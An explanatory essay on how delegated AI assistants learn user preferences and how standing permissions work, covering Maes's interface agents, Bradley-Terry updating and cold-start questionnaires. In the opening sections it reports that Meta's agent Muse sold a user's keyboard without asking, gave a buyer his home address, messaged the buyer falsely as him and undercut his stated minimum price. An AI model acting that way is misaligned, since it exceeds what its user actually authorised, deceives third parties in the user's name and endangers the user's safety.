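# How AI assistants learn a user's preferences, and when to trust them to act

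## What a delegated assistant does and what it needs to know

A delegated assistant is an AI system that recommends options to a person and may also act for them, for example by buying, booking or replying. Recommender systems for films and shopping date from the 1990s. Assistants that also carry out the choice reached ordinary customers much later. In August and September 2026, SpaceXAI, Meta and OpenAI each released one that signs in to a person's accounts and keeps working while the person is away. Such an assistant does better the more it knows about what the person wants, which it learns from questions, feedback and the record of past use. As its work improves, the person has less reason to check each piece, and may stop checking before the assistant's track record justifies it.

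Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, had almost no record by which to judge Meta's agent, Muse, when he let it sell his computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026 (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, Associated Press). Within a day, Muse had accepted a buyer's offer and given the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged him from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!", although Robb was not there and knew nothing of the deal.

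Meta later told Robb that the disclosure resulted from "always allow" permissions, which he had granted when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile. He had put his pickup address in a template there for Muse to use in answering buyers, but he assumed that Muse would check with him before giving out the address or accepting an offer. On another item he was selling, Muse seemingly suggested that he would take $100 less than his minimum. Meta acknowledged the pricing error and offered no further comment.

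### Recommending, permitting and relying

When an assistant only recommends an action, the user can catch a mistake before it has any effect. If Muse had shown Robb the offer and proposed accepting it, he could have rejected a bad price or time by typing "no". Muse acted without asking, so Robb's first chance to review the deal came after a stranger had reached his house. Some actions also can't be undone. Robb largely disconnected Muse from his apps, but the buyer still had the address. SpaceXAI warns users in *Approvals, security, and privacy*, a help page for its Grok Bot agent, that an approval "does not reverse work already completed".

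An assistant often moves from recommending to acting within one task. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration of dots, OpenAI's agents. A dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two deliveries with prices. The user picks one, and the dot pulls up the order details and waits for approval before placing the order.

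The user in that demonstration gives two kinds of answer. Picking a meal expresses a preference, meaning what the user wants. Approving the order gives the assistant permission to do a particular thing. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* makes the same distinction, describing the controls over what ChatGPT may do in a connected app as separate from memory and personalisation.

One of Robb's complaints concerned a preference and the other a permission. He had stated his minimum price outright, and Muse got it wrong. According to Meta, he had permitted Muse to give out the address, but he didn't want it to do so. More data about his price preferences would not have prevented this. Muse would have needed to ask him before giving out the address, or to have had a narrower permission from the start. A standing permission is an approval, given once, that lets an assistant take a kind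 of action from then on without asking. It poses a separate design problem because the user has to judge in advance cases they have not yet seen.

In practice, preferences and permissions overlap, because people also have preferences about when an assistant should ask. An assistant can try to learn these like any others. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) advertises that after a few tasks the company's agents "know when to ping versus keep going". The risk is that an assistant treats its guess about when to ask as a permission that nobody gave. Cursor, the coding-tool company whose accounts Grok Bot uses, is more cautious. Its *Work with Grok Bot* advises backing safety boundaries with approvals and explicit rules "rather than memory alone".

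A user's reliance on an assistant can also differ from their trust in it. Trust is a belief or attitude: the user expects the assistant to do what they want. Reliance is accepting the assistant's output or letting it act. Robb relied on Muse more than he trusted it. He believed it would check with him before closing a deal, but the permission he had given allowed it to close deals alone. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert interviewed for CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026), avoids relying on agents more than he trusts them. He would love the help, but he does not trust any agent on the market with his email, bank details or health records.

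A SpaceXAI sales employee quoted on the company's launch page is at the other extreme. The employee showed Grok Bot a workflow once, now trusts it "to run forever", and no longer verifies or reviews the work. A testimonial in an advertisement is poor evidence of how people in general behave, but this one is a clear example of someone trusting an assistant without checking its work. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the assistant is on the task at hand, so whether this employee's trust is calibrated depends on how often the workflow goes wrong. One demonstration cannot establish that, and a long run of good work on a different task, such as drafting emails, would be only weak evidence of it.

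Researchers call it complacency when people check a system less because it has usually been right. After many successes, a user may even be right to check a little less. Premature trust here means letting an assistant act unchecked before its record on that kind of task justifies it. Robb had no long run of successes to go on, and he never decided to stop checking. His case still counts as premature trust because the definition depends on what he let Muse do.

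### How an assistant comes to know what a person wants

To sell a keyboard well, an assistant needs to know the lowest acceptable price and the pickup address, both of which Robb had supplied. It also needs to know when he is at home, how late a stranger may call, and whether a buyer may have the address before Robb has agreed to the sale. People seldom tell a human helper such things, because the helper would guess most of them or ask. The message "Yep, I'm here!" was factually wrong, and a better model of Robb's preferences would not have corrected it.

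Explicit feedback is what a user says about their preferences, for instance in ratings, survey answers and corrections. Implicit feedback is what an assistant infers from behaviour, such as choices, edits and ignored suggestions. The choice of meal in OpenAI's demonstration is implicit feedback. The user preferred one of two deliveries, on one evening, at the prices shown. The reason might have been the food, the cost or the waiting time, and each would point to a different suggestion the next night. Asking would reveal the reason, but it would interrupt someone who is busy enough to be working through dinner.

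All of this goes into the interaction history, the stored record of the user's requests, choices, corrections and conversations with the assistant. Memory is the part of the assistant that keeps facts and preferences from earlier sessions and brings them into later ones. It selects what to keep and, increasingly, interprets it. ChatGPT's memory was once a list that the user managed. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* describes the newer version as a profile that ChatGPT writes, partly from inference, and OpenAI acknowledges that the summary page may not show all of it. A user who sees a wrong belief about their diet on the page can delete it, but a wrong belief that the page omits can keep affecting suggestions.

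At first, an assistant has too little history to personalise well. Designers call this period the cold start. Onboarding, the questions and permissions a user goes through when first setting up an assistant, supplies some of the missing information, and connecting existing accounts supplies far more. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to someone's credit card takes in the whole transaction history almost at once, and that there is "no taking back" data it has already seen. The cold start can therefore be short for the assistant, but the user has no equivalent shortcut. Set-up screens ask for access on the first day, when the user knows nothing about how this assistant behaves with their accounts.

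OpenAI spreads those requests out. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found that his dot began with access only to its own virtual computer and asked for more when a task required it, at a pace that let him "get comfortable" with expanding what it could do. This at least ties each permission to a task the user can picture. But Voorhees wrote within days of the launch, and his growing comfort is better evidence that the requests were well paced than that the agent is reliable.

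Once a dot starts making suggestions, the user's history is no longer an independent record of what they like. If the dot proposes two restaurants and the user picks one, the dot becomes more likely to suggest that restaurant again. A third restaurant that the dot never proposed gets no such boost, even though the user might have liked it. In this feedback loop, recommendations affect the user's behaviour, and that behaviour becomes the data for later recommendations.

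### The personal agents of late 2026

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once, for example by remembering friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. Users can tell it to forget specific things. Muse checks with the user before "sensitive actions like sending an email or making a purchase" and keeps a log of what it has done and plans to do.

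A separate system, Sentinel, controls Muse's access to the internet and to connected services. Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can let Muse read data without letting it write, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start to approve by reflex, so Muse goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Robb's sale seems to have gone ahead under this exception. If so, either the system rated giving a home address to a stranger as lower-risk, or his "always allow" setting overrode the rating.

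OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September 2026 for adult subscribers to its more expensive plans. Access for large organisations is off by default, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. A dot keeps its context across the ChatGPT app, Slack and Microsoft Teams. Since late October, some American users have also been able to text their dot, which uses the same memory. Users can switch off memory sharing between dots and ChatGPT, but Grantham-Philips notes that this does not automatically delete what the dot has already received.

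According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users set the goals and define what a dot may do on its own, and there is a separate check before it acts. Keverenge adds that a dot's unprompted background research uses read-only tools, that users can write Custom Rules to require approval or block an action, and that users must always do some jobs themselves, such as changing a password. For connected apps in ChatGPT generally, OpenAI offers settings that range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". An approval card may include an "Always allow" button, but not for actions that need additional safety review. OpenAI says these may include actions such as making purchases, sending messages and sharing sensitive personal information.

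Grok Bot is the oldest of these products, by only weeks. SpaceXAI launched it in beta on 11 August 2026 for subscribers to its top plan and to two Cursor plans. According to Cursor, a Bot retains stable preferences, important facts and summaries of its work. Users can also teach it a browser task by doing the task once while it records the screen for up to ten minutes. Cursor tells users to treat the result as a draft, add rules for failures and approvals, and test it on something safe before scheduling it, but the sales employee on the launch page doesn't mention any of these steps.

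As of 23 November 2026, Grok Bot runs most actions without asking by default. Auto Review, a feature that relies on an AI model, examines each action and shows the user an approval card when it finds a reason to. The user can choose "Allow once", which covers only that action, or "Always allow", which saves a rule that lets "similar actions" run on their own. Some defaults are stricter. Email that a Bot writes during a scheduled routine stays a draft until the user presses Send, and a Bot must ask every time before it runs a command on the user's own computer.

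The products differ most clearly in how they handle purchases. Meta promises that Muse will check with the user before buying anything, and the dot in OpenAI's demonstration waited for approval of a dinner order. SpaceXAI also recommends requiring approval for purchases, but Grok Bot fills in a saved payment card at checkout without separate approval each time. The company advises users who want to approve every payment not to save a card.

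### Two questions

One view is that an assistant should learn what a person wants by watching what they do, because choices reveal preferences that people cannot easily put into words. Another is that it should ask, because the same behaviour can have many causes and the person often knows which one applies. A more cautious view is that the assistant should remain uncertain about what the person wants and ask whenever the benefit of the answer outweighs the disruption of the interruption. Others object that all three views treat preferences as fixed, when they change over time, partly because of the assistant's own suggestions.

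Two accounts of repeated use differ on whether people are justified in checking an assistant's work less over time. In one, a run of good results makes people complacent, and they cut back on checking faster than the assistant's record justifies. In the other, people learn where the assistant tends to fail, so they check less often but in the right places.

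## Learning by watching what the user does

In her 1994 article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, MIT Media Lab computer scientist Pattie Maes argued for learning from behaviour. According to *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture slides on the article, she saw two problems for any software agent that sorts a person's mail or schedules their meetings. The first was competence, meaning how the agent comes to know when to help, what to help with and how. The second was trust, meaning how to make sure the user feels comfortable handing tasks over.

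In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and Kozierok (1993) criticized the two existing ways of giving an agent its knowledge. Users could write the rules themselves, but they had to notice that a rule would help, express it in a formal language and revise it whenever their habits changed. Engineers could build the knowledge in, but that took a great deal of work, and the result was the same for every user and never changed. An agent that learns by watching the user requires little work from either group. It can also learn habits that users would never think to write down.

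Learning by watching the user works only when the task involves a lot of repetition and users differ from one another. Without repetition, there are no regularities to find, and if users all behave alike, engineers might do better to build the common pattern in. Filing mail meets both conditions, but Robb's sale of a single keyboard doesn't involve enough repetition.

### From remembered situations to a confidence

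Maes and Kozierok's agent stores each action the user takes, paired with the situation in which the user took it. For mail, the situation consists of features such as the sender, the recipients, the words in the subject line and whether the user has replied. *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes a meeting agent that records thirty-two such features of the invitation, any conflicting meetings and the user's week.

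When something new arrives, the agent measures its distance from each remembered situation by adding up the differences between their features, giving more weight to features that have predicted the user's actions well. It then takes the closest few situations, typically five, scores each action the user took in them, and selects the action with the highest score. An action's score is the sum of 1/distance over the situations in which the user chose it, so closer matches count for more.

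*Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems* (Fleming and Cohen, 1998) gives an example in which two of a user's filing habits conflict. The user files messages from David Fleming in a David folder and messages with the subject "Hockey pool" in a Hockey folder. Then David Fleming writes about the hockey pool. Of the four most similar past messages, two are in the David folder, at distances of 0.8714 and 0.8892, and two are in the Hockey folder, at 0.9086 and 0.9090. Each folder's score is the sum of the inverses of its distances. The David folder wins narrowly, 2.272 to 2.201, even though the subject line had predicted the folder in every past case and the sender in only 95%.

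A score alone does not tell the agent whether it knows enough to act, so it also computes a confidence:

confidence = [1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)] × (n₁ + n₂)/N

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest situation in which the user took the predicted action, and d₂ is the distance to the nearest one in which they did something else. The counts of close situations of each kind are n₁ and n₂, and N is the number of situations the agent looked up. The first factor grows as the supporting cases become nearer and more numerous than the opposing ones. The second shrinks when few past situations are close, so an agent with little experience tends to have low confidence even if the few it has point to the same action. For the hockey message, with two cases on each side, the confidence is 1 − 0.8714/0.9086, or about 0.04.

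The user sets two thresholds for this number. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and adds the action to a report the user can read later. Each kind of action has its own thresholds, so a user can require more confidence before the agent does something hard to reverse. Users of the meeting agent could add further conditions, such as letting it answer without asking only when the meeting was still some time away. Nothing in Meta's account suggests that Robb's "always allow" permission had any such condition.

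The thresholds are hard for the user to set because the agent's confidence score is not a probability. A score of 0.04 for the David folder does not mean that the folder has a 4% chance of being right. A user who sets the do-it threshold at 0.6 can't know how many mistakes that will let through until they have seen how often the agent was right at that level. Kozierok and Maes planned to show users this record in a graph that plotted each past prediction by its confidence and marked it right or wrong. Later researchers instead derived thresholds from how bad mistakes and interruptions would be.

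### Widening the agent's freedom as it succeeds

Maes and Kozierok thought it would probably be a bad idea to give people a highly capable and independent agent from the start. They cited Ben Shneiderman, a critic of such agents, who argued that one would leave users feeling that they had lost control and understanding. Maes and Kozierok argued that an agent avoids this if it starts with little background knowledge and develops its abilities gradually, because the user has time to learn how it makes decisions while it learns what the user does. It can also explain its actions in familiar terms, by pointing to a similar earlier situation in which the user did the same thing. Users can hand over tasks one at a time, or wait to hand over any until they are satisfied with the agent's predictions. Maes told *Wired* in 1995 that trust "has to be earned, and that always takes time," in an interview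 excerpted in Elon University's *Users will have less difficulty accepting agents*.

This is a good argument because the agent builds a record on the same kind of task, for the same person, before the user gives it more freedom. It predicts what the user will do while the user is still doing the work, so a wrong prediction does almost no harm. The sales employee who showed Grok Bot a workflow once and then stopped checking had no such record.

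Still, the record helps only a user who looks at it. Maes's second problem, as described in the Brandeis slides, was whether the user feels comfortable delegating, but a user can feel comfortable with an agent that is often wrong. The user also has less evidence once the agent starts to act alone, because they no longer make an independent decision to compare with the agent's and have only the report of completed actions.

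Kozierok and Maes tested seven meeting agents on several months' worth of invented invitations. They modelled a research group of a professor, her director and her students, gave each person a timetable and preferred meeting times, and wrote each person's replies to match. Wrong predictions became much rarer as the agents received more replies. Confidence in the correct predictions began to rise while confidence in the wrong ones stayed low, so a do-it threshold could be set between them. Repetition also helped a good deal. One simulated user had fairly complex and unusual preferences but disliked scheduling regular weekly meetings, so the agent received many similar one-off requests, which made the user easier to predict.

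These results support the claim about competence, at least for people who behave consistently. Maes and Kozierok expected real users' inconsistencies to slow the learning. They did not test the claim about trust, because no person had to decide how much to delegate or live with the consequences.

Tom Mitchell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a calendar assistant that had real users. An early version, which Maes and Kozierok discuss, predicted a meeting's location, duration and day of the week with two competing methods, a decision tree and a neural network. The assistant offered its predictions as default values, which the user could accept or overwrite. *Experience with a Learning Personal Assistant* (1994) draws on about five user-years of experience, during which the assistant learned several thousand rules about its users' scheduling preferences. This is much better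 evidence that an assistant can go on learning from ordinary use. However, the task was narrow and repetitive, and because the assistant only proposed defaults, the study did not test what happens when users let an assistant act.

The number of rules also reflects how much had to be relearned. Kozierok and Maes warned that specific time preferences change often in a university, as timetables do, while more general preferences last longer. Their agent deleted its oldest memories once it reached a maximum number, both to save space and to keep up with the user's changing habits.

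Fleming and Cohen complained that such agents handle ambiguity badly. Given the hockey message, the agent would have too little confidence to suggest anything and would probably do nothing, so the user would have to notice that the message was still there. In their alternative, the agent detects that two actions have similar scores and, if it has not bothered the user too much lately, asks which is right. It then proposes a general rule, such as filing everything headed "Hockey pool" in the Hockey folder, for the user to accept, edit or reject. The user could settle with one click what the agent might need many more messages to learn by watching.

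### What current assistants remember

Assistants built on large language models also use past interactions to handle new requests, but they usually store conclusions rather than examples, as Maes's agents did. Suppose a user mentions, while planning a trip, that she once took the 6 a.m. flight to Denver because her meeting started at noon. In a typical memory system, a language model reads the conversation and extracts short statements that may matter later, such as "prefers early flights". The system then stores each statement, often after comparing it with those it already holds so that it can merge duplicates and replace anything out of date.

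When the user makes a new request, the system retrieves the statements closest to it in meaning. It does this by comparing the request's embedding with each statement's. An embedding is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The system then adds the best matches to the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. The model itself has not changed, and it suggests a morning flight because the prompt now includes "prefers early flights".

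Storing preferences as statements removes much of the need for repetition that Maes described. A mail agent's record of past filing can't help choose a restaurant, because its features describe only mail. The statement "vegetarian" can inform a dinner booking, a flight meal and a birthday present, and the user has to mention it only once. Meta's promise that Muse can act on a detail mentioned once depends on a similar kind of record.

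But each step can lose information. The extracted statement about early flights left out the noon meeting, which was the reason for the choice. Partly to avoid this problem, Maes and Kozierok's agent kept individual examples instead of general rules, so no information was lost and the user could see which examples led to a suggestion. A modern assistant can do the same only if it links each statement to the conversation it came from. Retrieval can also miss the one fact that matters. For example, a search based on a request to book somewhere nice for Saturday may not find "Ana is allergic to nuts", because the two have little wording or meaning in common.

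The retrieval score can't replace Maes's confidence either, because it measures how relevant a statement is to the request, and a false statement can be highly relevant. An assistant that uses a do-it threshold needs a separate estimate of reliability.

### Learning from edits and corrections

Edits give an assistant more detail about a user's preferences than most other behaviour. Suppose an assistant drafts a four-paragraph email beginning "Dear Dr Lee", and the user cuts it to two sentences beginning "Hi Sam". The user has shown the assistant what was wrong and what a better version looks like. It is harder to work out how widely to apply the lesson. Perhaps the user likes short emails, or is on friendly terms with Sam, or was in a hurry.

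Maes and Kozierok's agents treated several kinds of behaviour as corrections. If the user ignored a suggestion and did something else, that counted as indirect feedback, and even reading messages in a different order from the agent's list could count. Users could also look through the report of automated actions and tell the agent not to repeat one. This early system learned by observation, but it sometimes relied on a question to interpret what it had observed. After a mistake, the meeting agent asked the user whether it had given too much or too little weight to something, such as the importance of the person who called the meeting. If the user accepted an invitation that the agent had expected them to decline, and gave the inviter's importance as the reason, the agent raised that person's rating.

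A current assistant can turn an edit into a statement and store it in memory like any other. It can also use corrections to train the model. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, argue that a general description of what someone likes cannot identify what to change in a particular answer. If a user wants concise troubleshooting advice, for example, one draft may bury the solution in background and need cutting, while another may leave out an essential step and need it added.

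The method trains a small add-on to a language model for each style of help, such as concise or thorough, and leaves the main model unchanged. The add-on writes an answer, and a critic explains what to change and what to keep. Given the original request, the style description and the criticism, the main model predicts the next word at each point in the add-on's answer. Training moves the add-on towards those predictions, so that it later produces the style without a reminder in the prompt. Training skips answers in which the critic finds nothing to fix. Once the add-ons are trained, another component selects one or a combination based on the user's request or conversation.

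Shen and colleagues report that this fits preferences better than describing the style in a prompt. However, other AI models supplied the feedback and judged the results. In one setting a model wrote the criticisms, and in the other it played a student whose next reply served as feedback on the tutor. The results are good evidence that models can learn from detailed corrections, but much weaker evidence about what real people's edits mean. Feedback from models and from users might differ at the gate, because a critic that finds nothing to change has at least read the answer, while a user who sends a draft unedited may not have.

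### Fitting preferences to choices

An edited email also contains a comparison, since the user preferred the version they sent to the one the assistant wrote. Other comparisons come from picking one of two flights, dinners or answers. The standard way to learn from them is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives the probability that a person will choose option A over option B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[u(A) − u(B)]))

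The utility u(A) is how much the person wants A. If A and B have equal utility, the person chooses A with probability 50%. This probability approaches 100% as A's utility rises further above B's, but never reaches it, which allows for slips and passing moods. The number β describes how consistent the person is. When β is large, they nearly always choose the option they want more.

An assistant cannot observe utility directly, so it assumes that utility depends on features it can observe. A flight's utility, for example, might be one weight times its cheapness plus another times its shortness. Together the weights form a hidden preference vector, which the assistant has to infer from the user's choices. It can look for the weights that make those choices most probable, or it can assign a probability to every possible set of weights and update these probabilities after each choice.

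To illustrate the updating, suppose an assistant initially gives a 50% chance each to "prefers cheap flights" and "prefers short flights". It offers one flight of each kind. A user who prefers cheap flights would pick the cheap one with probability 0.8, and a user who prefers short flights would still pick it with probability 0.3, perhaps because the saving is large. With β set to 1, the formula gives these probabilities if the cheap flight's utility is 1.39 higher than the short flight's for the first user and 0.85 lower for the second.

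The user picks the cheap flight. The assistant multiplies the starting chance of each preference by the probability that someone with that preference would make this choice, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for "prefers cheap flights" and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for "prefers short flights". Since 0.40 is 73% of the total, the chance that the user prefers cheap flights rises to 73%. A second cheap choice raises it to 88%. The assistant's forecast that the user will pick the cheap flight next time is lower, at 74%, because even someone who prefers cheap flights takes the short one a fifth of the time.

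### Borrowing from other users

Two choices changed the assistant's estimate a lot here because it was comparing only two possibilities. With many features, a new user's first few choices leave most of the weights uncertain, which is the cold start again. Other people's choices can help. If 80% of earlier users preferred cheap flights, the assistant can start with an 80% probability that a new user does too, instead of 50%. One choice of a cheap flight then raises the probability to 91%, higher than two choices did before.

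Maes told *Wired* that her group's agents, working for different people, were independently learning the same things, such as that messages from mailing lists matter less than personal ones. She said the agents learned faster when they collaborated.

Borrowing from other users makes an assistant slower to learn the preferences of someone who differs from them. If the new user picks the short flight, the assistant that started with a 50% probability that the user prefers cheap flights lowers it to 22%. The one that started at 80% lowers it only to 53%, so its best guess is still wrong after seeing the user's choice.

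Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, tested a method meant to gain the benefit and limit the harm. Simulated students each asked a tutor 24 questions. For each question, the system chose two of six teaching styles, such as worked examples or guiding questions, the tutor answered in both, and the student picked one answer. The system described each student with seven weights. Six represented how much the student liked each style regardless of the question, and the seventh represented how closely the student's choices followed another model's ratings of which style suited the question.

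After each session, the system used the student's choices to update its estimate of how preferences vary across students. It started from that estimate with the next student and adjusted it after each choice. The system used what it had learned from other students only when doing so had predicted previous students' choices better than learning about each student separately.

The researchers measured how far the displayed answers fell short of the best two available. Across three groups of 350 new students, their method reduced this shortfall by 44–48% compared with showing random pairs. Without what the method had learned from earlier students, the remaining shortfall was 29–31% larger. The method's advantage over learning about each student alone grew as it served more students, from 14–16% in the first quarter of arrivals to 27–31% in the last.

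Borrowing could also make things worse. In one of the three groups, a rival method that assumed students clustered around a single average did worse than learning about each student from scratch. In a separate simulation where users had nothing in common, borrowing without the safeguard produced a shortfall 13% larger than not borrowing at all.

An AI model played all the students. Two of the researchers also made 204 of the same comparisons, and the model agreed with them 74% and 73% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. That is a reasonable check on the simulation, but the researchers were judging what a described student would prefer rather than their own preferences. They also note that the style a student likes may not be the one that helps them learn.

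### When the choice was not the user's own

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that a choice depends on how much the person wants each option. Suppose instead that both cheap flights were for work and the user's employer requires staff to book the cheapest fare. The probability of picking the cheap flight was then 100%, whichever kind of flight the user prefers. Multiplying both starting chances by 1 leaves them at 50% each, so the two bookings provide no evidence about the user's taste. An assistant that doesn't know about the rule would still calculate an 88% chance that the user prefers cheap flights.

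More data makes the error worse. After ten cheap work flights in a row, the assistant is more than 99.99% sure that the user prefers cheap flights. It could guard against this by considering that a rule might explain the bookings. If it starts with a 50% chance that a rule governs them all, its confidence that the user prefers cheap flights rises only to 60% after two cheap flights. After ten, it falls back to 53%, because a rule would produce an unbroken run of cheap flights. But someone has to think of the rule and give it a sensible starting probability, and the assistant can't tell a rule from a very strong preference using the bookings alone.

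The mistaken assistant does well on work trips. The company's rule still applies, so the user books every cheap flight it suggests and its record keeps improving. Then the user asks it to arrange a family holiday. It has seen only two bookings, but its 74% forecast exceeds a 70% threshold for acting, so it buys the cheap flight with two connections. If it had asked after the first booking whether the choice was the user's or the company's, it would have avoided this mistake.

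## Asking the user directly

Asking users directly can help because their choices are often ambiguous. A traveller may pick a flight to comply with an employer's fare rule rather than out of preference. Even when travellers choose freely, their preferences are hard to infer because the options differ in many ways at once.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. A person would guess that Brown's small classes mattered and its earlier place in the alphabet did not. A standard Bradley-Terry model treats both differences as equally plausible reasons for the choice.

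One system asks the user to correct what it infers from their choices. For films, for example, a language model lists reasons someone might choose one over another, then groups them into ten dimensions such as emotional depth. After each choice, the system states in plain words what it would infer about the user's preferences. The user keeps or removes each inference or, in another version, moves it along a scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The system then looks for preference weights that fit the choices and stay close to what the corrections imply.

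Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Participants only corrected conclusions about a choice they had just made, while the reason was still fresh, and did not have to describe their tastes in general. Adding these corrections improved predictions of choices the system had not been given.

### Seeing and correcting the profile

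People can correct only what they can see, and Ben Shneiderman thought agents showed them too little. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), he and Maes debated whether people should delegate to software that learns their habits or keep control through better displays. Shneiderman wanted "direct manipulation", his 1982 term for interfaces in which users point at what they want, see the result immediately and can reverse it.

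Shneiderman's example was FilmFinder, which plots about 1,500 films by year and popularity. Users drag a slider to remove long films or press a button to see only dramas, and the display changes within a tenth of a second. If a film is missing, the user can find the slider that removed it. FilmFinder has no hidden model of the user's taste that could be wrong. He argued that people who understand a system and can predict what it will do are willing to take responsibility for the decisions they make with it. Robb had set Muse's permissions himself, but he could not predict what they would let it do.

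Maes replied that nobody could lay out the whole Web like this, and that people don't want to do some jobs themselves, no matter how good the interface is. She would not fix her own car engine even if it had a perfect interface. She also saw agents as adding to direct manipulation, not replacing it, and some of hers relied on explicit instructions. A user of Kasbah, her group's marketplace, could tell an agent to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9 and lower the price only near the end of two months. An agent could hardly have learned the $9 limit by watching a user who had never sold an album.

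Maes said she had concentrated on tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting a web page the user doesn't want. Shneiderman's concerns matter more for current agents, which can spend money and give out addresses.

Shneiderman and Maes agreed on more than the title of their debate suggests. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting that software could adapt "below the table" as long as users could still predict its behaviour, just as drivers don't need to know how the engine adjusts itself. He also praised a line on one of Maes's slides, "Make the user model available to the user", and complained that most work on agents ignored it. ChatGPT's memory page only partly follows this advice, since OpenAI acknowledges that the page may leave things out.

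A user can read their profile without understanding how the assistant will use it. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. When a man in the audience borrowed it to photograph the debate, most of his pictures were blurred because he didn't know that it focused only on a narrow area in the centre. Similarly, a user may approve "prefers cheap flights" because it describes their work trips, without realising that the assistant will apply it to a family holiday.

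### Choosing the first questions

A new user has no choices to interpret and no profile to correct, so designers have to decide what to ask. *Getting to Know You* (Rashid, Albert and colleagues, 2002) describes two kinds of questions that reveal little. A food recommender learns little by asking whether someone likes vanilla ice cream, because most people do. Asking whether someone liked Burkina Faso is also of little use to a travel recommender, because most people have never been there.

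Information theory measures how well a question separates people. If a share p of users would answer yes, a yes/no question gives, on average:

information in bits = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A yes-or-no question that splits users evenly gives 1 bit of information. If 95% of users answer alike, it gives 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits on average, because only one user in twenty gives the more informative answer.

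Suppose that users come in eight equally likely types. Identifying a user's type takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the designer needs at least three yes-or-no questions. Three are enough if every answer is accurate and each question halves the remaining types, from eight to four, then two, then one. If 95% of people give the same answer to each question, the designer needs at least eleven questions to get as much information on average. People also make mistakes. If they answer wrongly one time in ten, an evenly split question gives only 0.53 bits, and the minimum rises from three questions to six.

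The Burkina Faso problem requires one more step, multiplying the information by the chance that the user can answer. If 2% of users have been there and they are evenly split about it, the question gives 0.02 bits per person asked. That is less than a tenth of what the ice cream question gives if 95% of people like vanilla.

Rashid and colleagues applied this reasoning to MovieLens, a film recommendation site where new users had to rate ten films before they got any recommendations. They scored each film by multiplying its popularity, which they used to estimate whether the user had seen it, by the average information a rating of it provided. Popularity almost completely determined the score, so for the live trial they used the logarithm of the number of ratings to give the two factors more equal influence.

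Ignoring popularity failed in a pilot, where two users who saw only the films that divided opinion most each had to look through several hundred to find ten they could rate. The live trial covered 351 new users over ten days. Among those who finished signing up, people who saw the most popular films first needed an average of 1.9 pages of ten films. A method that used people's existing ratings to find other films they had probably seen took 2.3 pages, and the balanced method took 4.0. The site's old method, which showed mostly random films, took 7.0, but it served only people who had declined to try an experimental method.

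A quick sign-up did not guarantee good recommendations. In a simulation on past ratings, the method that asked about films the user had probably seen collected 57 ratings per person, yet its predictions were about as accurate as those based on eight ratings of random films. Rashid and colleagues suspected that it asked Star Trek fans about many Star Trek films, when a single rating would have revealed nearly as much.

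The evidence for balancing is weaker than the reasoning behind it. In the simulation, a balanced method predicted best, with popularity close behind, but this version of balancing did not use the logarithm and chose nearly the same films as popularity alone. The live trial did not measure accuracy. The finding that people must be able to answer the questions is better supported.

Designers can also ask about something broader than individual items. In a Microsoft study, *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?*, Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi (2020) asked 23 people to pick their favourites from a dozen articles and a dozen images and explain why. The researchers turned these explanations into four tick-box questions about qualities people like (such as "funny" or "rustic"), activities they enjoy, things that inspire them and their current goals.

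They then gave 518 online workers either these four questions or one of three more familiar questionnaires. Afterwards, the workers bookmarked articles and images that interested them, and a model predicted the bookmarks from their answers. The F1 score in the table combines the share of predicted bookmarks that were right with the share of actual bookmarks that the model predicted. A perfect score is 1.

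| Questionnaire | Median time | How informative users thought it was (1–7) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose topics of interest | 16 seconds | 4.64 | 0.30 |
| Rate twelve items | 55 seconds | 4.51 | 0.30 |
| Ten-item personality test | 29 seconds | 3.29 | 0.26 |
| Qualities, activities, inspirations and goals | 38 seconds | 3.92 | 0.34 |

The four new questions predicted best, and dropping any one of them lowered the score to 0.28 or 0.29. Users wrongly expected that choosing topics or rating items would reveal more. But Schnabel and colleagues had built the answer options from people's comments on the test articles, which probably gave the new questions an advantage they would not have with other material. Even the new questions scored low.

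All four questionnaires took a typical user less than a minute. Microsoft advises designers to keep such sessions short, ask only for the minimum and consider making them optional. It recommends them only when other ways of overcoming the cold start have failed, because they distract people from what they came to do.

### Letting a language model conduct the interview

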